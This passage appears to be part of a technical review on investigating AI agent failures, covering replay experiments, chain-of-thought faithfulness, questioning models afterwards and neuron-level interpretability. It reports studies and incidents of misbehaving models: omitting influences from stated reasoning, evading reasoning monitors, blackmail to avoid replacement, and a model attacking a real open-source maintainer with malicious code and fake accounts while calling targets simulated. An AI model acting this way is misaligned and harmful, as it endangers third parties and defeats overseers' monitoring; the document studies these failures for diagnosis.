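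The method also makes the sensible but unproven assumption that if the agent originally picked A, deleting a sentence that favours B can never make it switch to B. Other ways of using random numbers give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and no experiment on the outputs can show which is right. Only knowledge of the provider's sampling software could settle it. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not release. And after the edited text diverges from the original, the method applies the same random numbers to different sentences, so it is less clear what keeping them fixed means.

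### Experiments that replay failed runs

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label failures automatically. A language model given the correct answer went through each failed run from the beginning. At each step, it proposed a small correction that didn't give away the solution, and the agents then redid everything after that step. The decisive step was the first one whose correction led to success. The team also took successful runs, corrupted one step in each and kept the runs that then failed. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems.

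They used these labels to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the decisive step by reading the log alone. When neither model was given the correct answer to the task, AgenTracer-8B found the right step in 21 per cent of the long Who&When runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 19 per cent. On the short runs, Claude did slightly better, with 39 per cent to AgenTracer's 37.

The labelling method tries each correction only once, so a useless correction can appear to work by luck. If any re-run has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one useless correction appears to work over 20 steps is 88 per cent, and the method would label the first one that did. Corrupting successful runs has the opposite problem, because a re-run might have failed even without the corruption, as half of Luan and colleagues' re-runs did.

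Planted errors are also often harmless. *VERSE* (2026) reports 3,868 single faults planted in 297 solved traces. Overall, 36 per cent of the faults turned success into failure. The rate was 44 to 50 per cent for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but only 7 per cent for faults in the context. There's therefore a fair chance that an obvious mistake in a trace made no difference to the outcome.

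DoVer tests explanations of a failure one at a time. It divides a run into attempts at the task, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction to fix it. The agents then resume from the edited step three times. The explanation counts as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the new instruction in at least two re-runs but made little or no progress.

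| Tasks | Explanations tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Inconclusive results were common because the agents often couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

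The DoVer paper compares its method with two that criticize the final answer, neither of which rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs in the mixed set. But those comparisons don't show how often the agents would have succeeded from the same checkpoints without an edit. If that rate were 30 per cent, an edit that had no effect would still pass the two-out-of-three test 22 per cent of the time.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) includes the missing control: it rolled 55 wrong runs back to a checkpoint and compared several repairs with simply retrying. A general instruction to re-check the work repaired 36 per cent of the runs, significantly more than retrying did. Sending the sum to a calculator did not clearly beat retrying, even though it seemed the natural fix for arithmetic mistakes.

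Choosing the right step also matters. In Luan and colleagues' study, one targeted instruction at a suspicious step repaired 20 per cent of failures, compared with 4 per cent for an instruction at a random step and 7 per cent for up to three complete re-runs. The targeted instruction also described the problem, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the location. In TraceElephant, replaying to check a diagnosis raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by only three percentage points.

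*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. The method proposes a faulty step, adds a repair message there and re-runs the agent. If the agent then succeeds, the method compares the two runs to decide on the final location of the error. On all four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same underlying model, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the tests included good controls, namely irrelevant repairs and repairs at the wrong step, but did not measure how faithfully the method had restored the original run.

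Even a successful repair may not be at the origin of the fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by whether the suggested intervention works, makes this point about its own scores. In the refund case, checking the order numbers before payment could work without showing the shop which of its four explanations was true.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Investigators can apply the same method to the sentences a model writes before it acts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that this requires restoring only text, not an environment. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Many continuations began with a sentence that meant the same as the original, so the researchers separated these from the rest and measured the original sentence's importance by how much the final answers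 differed between the two groups. A few sentences, typically ones in which the model made a plan or went back over an earlier step, had far more effect than the others.

Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. In scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced, sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did so.

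### Artificial edits, simulators and earlier misbehaviour

The easiest way to edit a model's reasoning is to write a new sentence and paste it in, but the model may never have written it on its own. *Thought Branches* instead samples many continuations and keeps those in which the model expresses the desired idea in its own words. Pasted sentences had smaller and less stable effects than resampled ones. An investigator who pasted in "I should check the order number" and saw no change might wrongly conclude that checking wouldn't have helped.

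Where text appears also affects how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, tool or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the source. To test the effect of a false tool result, the shop should put the edit in a tool result, not in a note to the agent.

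An edited record can also contradict systems outside it. Suppose the agent has already refunded order B, and the shop changes the record to show a refund of order A instead. If the agent then checks the payment service, it will find a refund of B that isn't in its record, which would be very unlikely in a real run. The shop can avoid this by restarting the agent from a point before the refund or by changing the payment service's records as well.

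A simulated environment is often the only safe choice when the original actions did harm. Anthropic used one to investigate the 2026 incidents, with a Claude model generating the tool results. It warns that the agent's behaviour in such a simulation may be unrepresentative. For example, a simulated payment service might return suspiciously tidy replies, or give a different price for the same order each time the agent asks. If the shop has a restored copy of its real systems, it can test the simulator by re-running the agent from the unedited record in both and comparing the failure rates.

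The part of the trace that the investigator keeps can also affect the result. Anthropic notes that a model restarted after a series of harmful actions may misbehave partly because it is continuing the behaviour already in the transcript. Such a test could make the edited evidence look unimportant, even though the same edit might have stopped the model at the beginning. Restarting at several points, including one before the first harmful action, would show whether the edit has less effect as the misbehaviour builds up.

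Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because both groups of samples go through the same grader. If the grader misses a fifth of the wrong refunds, the shop's rates of 30 and 2 per cent will be measured as 24 and 1.6 per cent, but the ratio between them stays the same. This holds only if the grader is equally unreliable in both groups. An edit that changes how the agent explains itself might also change how often the grader accepts its explanation, so where possible the shop should grade the payment request rather than the agent's account of it.

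## What a model's stated reasons are worth as evidence

The shop might hope to read the refund agent's own account instead of running the experiments. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before it chose an order number, that text covers the step missing from the log. It may contain a sentence such as "the document lists this customer's order as B", which an investigator could easily copy into the report as the cause.

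A model's stated reasoning affects what it does, because each new token depends on all the text before it. If the agent writes order B's number in its reasoning, it will probably send that number to the payment service. But the model also does a great deal of arithmetic to choose each token, and only the chosen token appears in the text. A document can therefore make the model more likely to choose order B without the model mentioning the document. Training that rewards correct final answers doesn't penalize the model for leaving an influence out of its reasoning.

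### The hint test

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it includes the factors that determined the answer. To test this, they need to know one of those factors in advance, so they add one themselves. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

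Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models vary from run to run. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with four options, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the other two. Those 40 average 20 per option, so chance probably accounts for about 20 of the 200 switches and the hint for the other 180. If the model mentioned the hint in 45 cases, its score is 45/180, or 25 per cent.

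Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now far behind the best, so these rates are only of historical interest.

Based on the log, there was an 11 per cent chance that the misleading document was involved. If the agent mentions such a document in only a quarter of the runs in which it is misled, finding no mention lowers that chance to about 8 per cent. A mention would be more useful because the shop could look for the document, but it still wouldn't prove that the document caused the error, since the memory store might have returned the same wrong number.

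A low score on the hint test doesn't show that the same model would leave out as much during a long task, because a model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. In a real incident, nobody planted the cause, so the investigator has to establish by other means, such as resampling, that a factor influenced the agent before counting that factor's absence from the reasoning as an omission.

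### What current models can leave out

Researchers have most recently measured how much a model can leave out of its stated reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from this testing that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

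One such property is a model's need to write out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out unprompted in ordinary use.

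OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what they write. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, and so can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models improve.

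Looking up an order number is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could easily do it, or get it wrong, without leaving any sign in its reasoning.

### Omissions, rationalizations and biased readings

Stated reasoning can mislead an investigator in at least three ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Failure | In the refund case | Test | Result that points to it |
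|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted cause | A document led the agent to order B, but the agent never mentioned it | Remove the document | The choice changes |
| Reason supplied afterwards | The agent was already set on order B, then cited a matching customer name | Remove the matching name | The choice stays the same |
| Biased reading | The agent relied on the document and dismissed clear signs that it was out of date | Show those signs to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the trace | The fresh copy reads them correctly |

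Overdetermination can spoil the second test. If the agent had two sufficient reasons, the investigator has to remove both.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to try such tests. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

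Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that description explained the attack. They restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the code, giving it a summary of its earlier work and simulated tool results. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

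The claim that the maintainer was simulated looks like a reason the model supplied afterwards, since it attacked whether or not it would call the maintainer simulated when asked. But this compares only its answers with its actions, and its reasoning during the task may have differed from both. Anthropic found that another of its models, by contrast, did act on its reasoning about a target. That model backed off in every re-run when researchers inserted a statement that the target was real, and in none when they inserted one that the internet was simulated.

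Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs of bias. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one. All of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the model to continue.

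Some of that lopsidedness might appear without any bias. The maintainer really was human, so a model had good arguments for that conclusion and mostly bad ones for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. A fairer test would include targets that really are simulated. The comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did with the same evidence, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

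Anthropic ran the table's third test on a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result by itself, judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted only 1 per cent as real. The figures differ partly because the copies had to say whether the results were real, whereas the original model had not addressed the question for 27 per cent of its actions. But for another 72 per cent it had described the results as part of a simulation, so its context seems to have distorted its interpretation.

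None of this shows whether the model believed its bad arguments, because it could have written the same text without believing them.

### Questioning a model after the event

An investigator can also question the model directly by cutting the trace at a chosen step, inserting a message from a person and sampling many answers. The shop could cut the refund agent's trace just after it retrieved its documents and ask which order it was about to refund and where it had found the number. Each question starts from a clean copy of the trace, so earlier questions can't influence later ones.

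The model has no memory of the incident apart from the trace. If the same model reads exactly the same text, it repeats nearly the same internal computation, so its answer could in principle draw on whatever produced the original choice. But the answer could also be a guess that any reader of the trace might make. The investigator can test this by asking a different model the same question about the trace. If that model explains the choice equally well, the first model's answer is no evidence of self-knowledge.

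Small changes in the question can change the answer. Anthropic found that Claude often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet. In the AISI experiments, six of seven models often went ahead with attacks even though they said, when asked, that the attacks would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues saw a clear mismatch between answers and actions in only three of the seven when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

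A question can also give a model an idea it didn't already have. In a larger set of simulated tests, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the test was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time. These percentages are consistent with two explanations: the model may have noticed during the run without writing it down, or it may have worked out the purpose only when asked.

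A model's answers also depend on who it has been told will read them. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm. With the same evidence in front of the model, the share of answers admitting this rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read.

A model's answers also depend on where the investigator stops the trace. Shortly after Mythos 5 had decided to upload the malicious code, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the code, it almost never did. The rate rose again to about 40 per cent after the software replaced older parts of the trace with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues saw a similar drift in their incident, where the model more often called the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence to support it.

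An investigator who asks a model one question at one point in the trace could get almost any answer. It is safer to ask at several points, using several wordings, including leading questions in both directions, and to report all the results.

### Can models report their own internal states?

In a more controlled study of self-reports, *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour did. This suggests that models have some private access to their own tendencies, but the advantage held only for simple tasks.

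In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern associated with a particular word to a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the word about 20 per cent of the time, and rarely reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing. The ability seems to be real but unreliable.

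Models can also describe a method they didn't use. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. An agent that explains a wrong refund might likewise describe how people usually make such mistakes.

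### When investigators see only a summary

Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the original. The investigator then cannot tell whether something missing from the summary was also missing from the original reasoning. The summary is also a poor basis for re-running the agent, because the model originally continued from the full reasoning.

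AISI's first account of its incident used summaries for at least some of the evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a diagram from AISI's August technical report that labels the excerpt from the model's reasoning "summarised". In the accompanying post, *Incident Report*, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI doesn't attribute this uncertainty to the summaries in the post, and better access to the model's reasoning might not have resolved it.

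For the follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they analysed, so they could count how often models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in runs where they attacked. The rate ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. A count like that is hard to make from summaries, because the relevant words may be an aside, which a summary could easily omit while keeping the plan. In one passage, for example, Mythos 5 called a public discussion "presumably staged" and added in brackets that another user in it was real.

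Still, the summarized excerpt in the August report was valuable because it showed the agent planning to delay a supportive comment from its second account so that the comment would look independent. The public posts alone would not have shown that the delay was deliberate.

### The case for using stated reasoning

Anthropic has good reason to distrust a model's account of why it acted. In July 2026 it reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and acknowledged relying too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. In Anthropic's tests, new AI monitors that read a model's reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

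Even so, Anthropic trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and studies of activations depend heavily on technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. Familiarity with a source helps investigators recognize its usual errors, though it doesn't make the source accurate. Järviniemi and colleagues also call the reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident at all, while admitting that they have no clear way to verify what models write about themselves.

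A stronger argument applies to long tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. When a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes its working memory, and leaving out a necessary step would damage the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called reading this text a promising but imperfect way to detect misbehaviour in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and warned that it might be fragile. AISI's 40-minute figure suggests they were right to worry, since fewer tasks now force a model to write. But an agent that plans an attack over many hours still has to write a lot.

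The biases found so far favour arguments for carrying on, so a passage that reveals a plan, like the one about the delayed comment, deserves more trust than one that excuses it. A statement is also more useful if somebody can check it against something else. If the refund agent wrote that a document listed order B, the shop can find the document, delete the sentence about order B and re-run the agent. Without the agent's remark, the shop might have had to try every document in the context.

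## Looking for causes inside a trained network

Suppose the shop checks the memory store, the documents and the order list, and finds nothing wrong. The only explanation left on its list is that the model misread a correct reference. If the shop uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it can feed the same text in again and record every activation. This recovers the original activations, apart from small rounding differences. They are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and nobody designed them to mean anything in particular.

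### What diagnosis assumes about a machine

The five-gate adding circuit suits classical diagnosis well because its gates are separate, each one is either working or faulty, and a table gives a working gate's output for every input.

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons. In its simplest form, a neuron computes

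activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the numbers in the list, the w's are weights learned in training, and f is a fixed function that flattens low values. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

A neuron has no "working" and "faulty" states. If its activation is 0.4 in the failed run and 0.9 in a successful one, the difference may have moved the model towards order B or had no effect.

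The parts may not be separate either. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Two neurons could hold three concepts like this:

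| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Colorado | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's row and adds the results. If only a cat is present, "cat" scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which the layer can ignore because they are negative. If a car and Colorado are both present, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and "car" and "Colorado" each score only 0.5. The scheme works if concepts seldom occur together. But neuron 1 has no meaning by itself, so an investigator can't sensibly call it the faulty part.

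A deeper problem is that the network's internal parts have no specification. When a model misreads an order number, its multiplications and additions are all correct, so Reiter's method has no contradiction to start from. The shop has a specification for the final action, which is to refund the order the customer named, but nobody has one for a particular neuron in layer 28. Researchers often speak of circuits, larger groups of units that carry out a task together, but *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is and where one ends.

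### Testing a simple account of a network

An investigator can write a short description of the network in discrete steps and reason about that instead, provided the description is accurate. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is accurate. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a practical test for neural networks that swaps activations between inputs.

For example, a tiny network might be meant to approve a refund only if the item is damaged, the customer has a receipt and the purchase is recent. Each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. One hidden unit, h, adds the first two conditions, and another, k, copies the third. The network approves the refund if h + k is greater than 2.5.

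In the proposed account, the network first computes V, which is true if the item is damaged and has a receipt. It then approves the request if V is true and the purchase is recent. The investigator claims that h stores V, and tests this by running one request with the value of h copied from another request.

| Request | h | k | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: damaged, no receipt, recent | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
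| 2: damaged, receipt, not recent | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| 1, with h taken from 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Approve |

The network refuses both requests but approves the combination. The account predicts this, because V is true in request 2 and the purchase in request 1 is recent. In general, the account A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every pair of inputs b and s,

N(b, with h taken from s) = A(b, with V taken from s).

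The 8 possible requests form 64 ordered pairs, and the account passes on all of them. A wrong account can also score well. Suppose the investigator had claimed that h stores whether the customer has a receipt and the purchase is recent. This account fails on 12 pairs but passes on the other 52, or 81 per cent, mainly because the network refuses most requests and the account predicts that it will. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the test includes pairs for which rival accounts predict different results.

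In real networks, V may be spread over many units, so later versions of the test search for a suitable direction across a whole layer. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied one of these versions to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model whether a price fell between two limits. The best-fitting account had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

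### When several accounts pass

A second account of the tiny network also passes all 64 swaps. In this account, h stores how many of the first two conditions hold, and the network approves when the total reaches three. One account describes checking conditions and the other describes counting them, but no swap distinguishes the two because a count of 0 and a count of 1 always lead to the same decision.

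An artificial edit does separate them. If the investigator sets k to 2 in request 1, the total is 3 and the network approves, as the counting account predicts. But k is never 2 on a real request, so someone could object that the edit shows little about how the network normally works.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested systematically whether a network's behaviour can have more than one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Several algorithms matched the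 same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

Larger networks have far more candidate explanations, but they also handle far more inputs, each of which could rule some out. Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model to check which effect is stronger. The difficulty may also depend on how much freedom an investigator has in matching an explanation to the network's activations. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a sufficiently flexible matching can fit any algorithm to any network. Their matching scored 100 per cent on a grammatical task using language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Allowing only simple matchings avoids this result but requires an assumption about how the network stores information.

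Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is often reasonable for a repair but less satisfactory for a report on causes, because two explanations that fit every past request may predict different behaviour on the next unusual one. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. Investigators can also keep designing new edits to the network until the rival explanations make different predictions, which they can't do with an incomplete log.

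### When other parts compensate

The most obvious way to test a part of a network is to switch it off. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a few attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) that copied the name "Mary" to the end. Switching off all these heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead.

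Tom McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads. They found it in a 7-billion-parameter model that had developed backups without any training that deliberately switched parts off. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found that the compensation is usually partial and varies a lot between prompts. Some of it comes from a routine rescaling step near the end of the network, which amplifies the remaining signals.

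This is the same pre-emption problem as in the rock example. A head may have produced the wrong order number even if switching it off changes nothing. The investigator can switch off the suspected head while holding the backup heads at the values they had in the failed run, as in Halpern's 2015 definition. If the model then picks order A, the suspected head was a cause.

The test can also make a unit look more important than it is. Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the unit's normal role. It is usually safer to replace the unit's value with its value from a similar, successful run. In the refund case, the shop could take that value from a run in which the model read the reference correctly.

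### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Before testing a part, investigators have to decide which parts to consider. In its 2023 work on a small language model, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. It used a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The training minimizes

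(difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones)² + λ × (sum of the feature values),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. People then read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "order numbers" or "apologies".

The rebuilt activations leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The cause of the wrong refund could be in the part left out. The features also depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that in one large set only about 30 per cent of the features matched.

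An attribution graph extends the idea to a whole answer. Anthropic's 2025 method replaces the model's MLP neurons with features from a related tool called a transcoder, calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and discards the weak links. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

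Anthropic said the graphs gave it satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the model attended to, so they don't explain why it attended to those tokens. This is a serious gap for the shop, because a model that misreads an order number may have attended to the wrong number.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the graph between the model's own neurons instead of using a replacement network. It finds that MLP neurons describe the computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Using the model's own neurons avoids the errors a replacement introduces, but an investigator still has to work out what each neuron contributes.

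### Turning activations into words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English. One model writes a paragraph about the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Training favours paragraphs that allow a good reconstruction. Accurate descriptions should help, but the second model may rebuild the activation well even from a paragraph with some false details, and Anthropic warns that the paragraphs can include made-up claims.

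The template lens is simpler. For each word, it averages the activations that occur just before that word in a large body of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles the average. One way to measure the resemblance is

score(word) = cosine of the angle between the activation and the word's average,

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the activation has something in common with passages that express doubt. But the lens returns only single words, and a model may produce a similar activation when it is about to quote somebody else's doubts.

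Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools on a concept as meaningful evidence, but it still gave such readings from the 2026 Claude incidents little weight. Agreement would show that the activation contains the concept, but the concept might be there without affecting the model's next action. If both tools indicated "order B" before the model had written the number, the shop would know which activation to test. To find out whether that activation affected the choice, the shop would have to replace it with one from a successful run and see whether the model still chose order B.

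### The dispute over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this view was largely mistaken. He had helped to create it. In 2023 an automated project he started at OpenAI classed about 1.7 per cent of one model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

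He now estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks a neuron that appears to detect an arbitrary mixture of things has usually expanded from one pattern to related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

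He also revisits the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cats and cars in the image model InceptionV1. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share. He blames the model's messy later layers on its architecture. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

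Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations he includes. His colleagues published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

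Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. Another model used them to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because it compared text on the subject a neuron responds to with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

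Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach similar conclusions by a different method. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An investigator who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects, even though the neuron adds the same thing in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

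They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an activation affects the words the model is likely to produce later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in their October 2026 *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, and describe an improved version of the lens that removes most of that noise. The 1 per cent figure may change as the lens improves.

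Critics question how much of this carries over to other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
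| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The critique also notes that Tigges and colleagues left out a group of neurons that processes every token. Including that group raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Neither figure directly measures whether a neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai has promised a separate test of the 90 per cent estimate.

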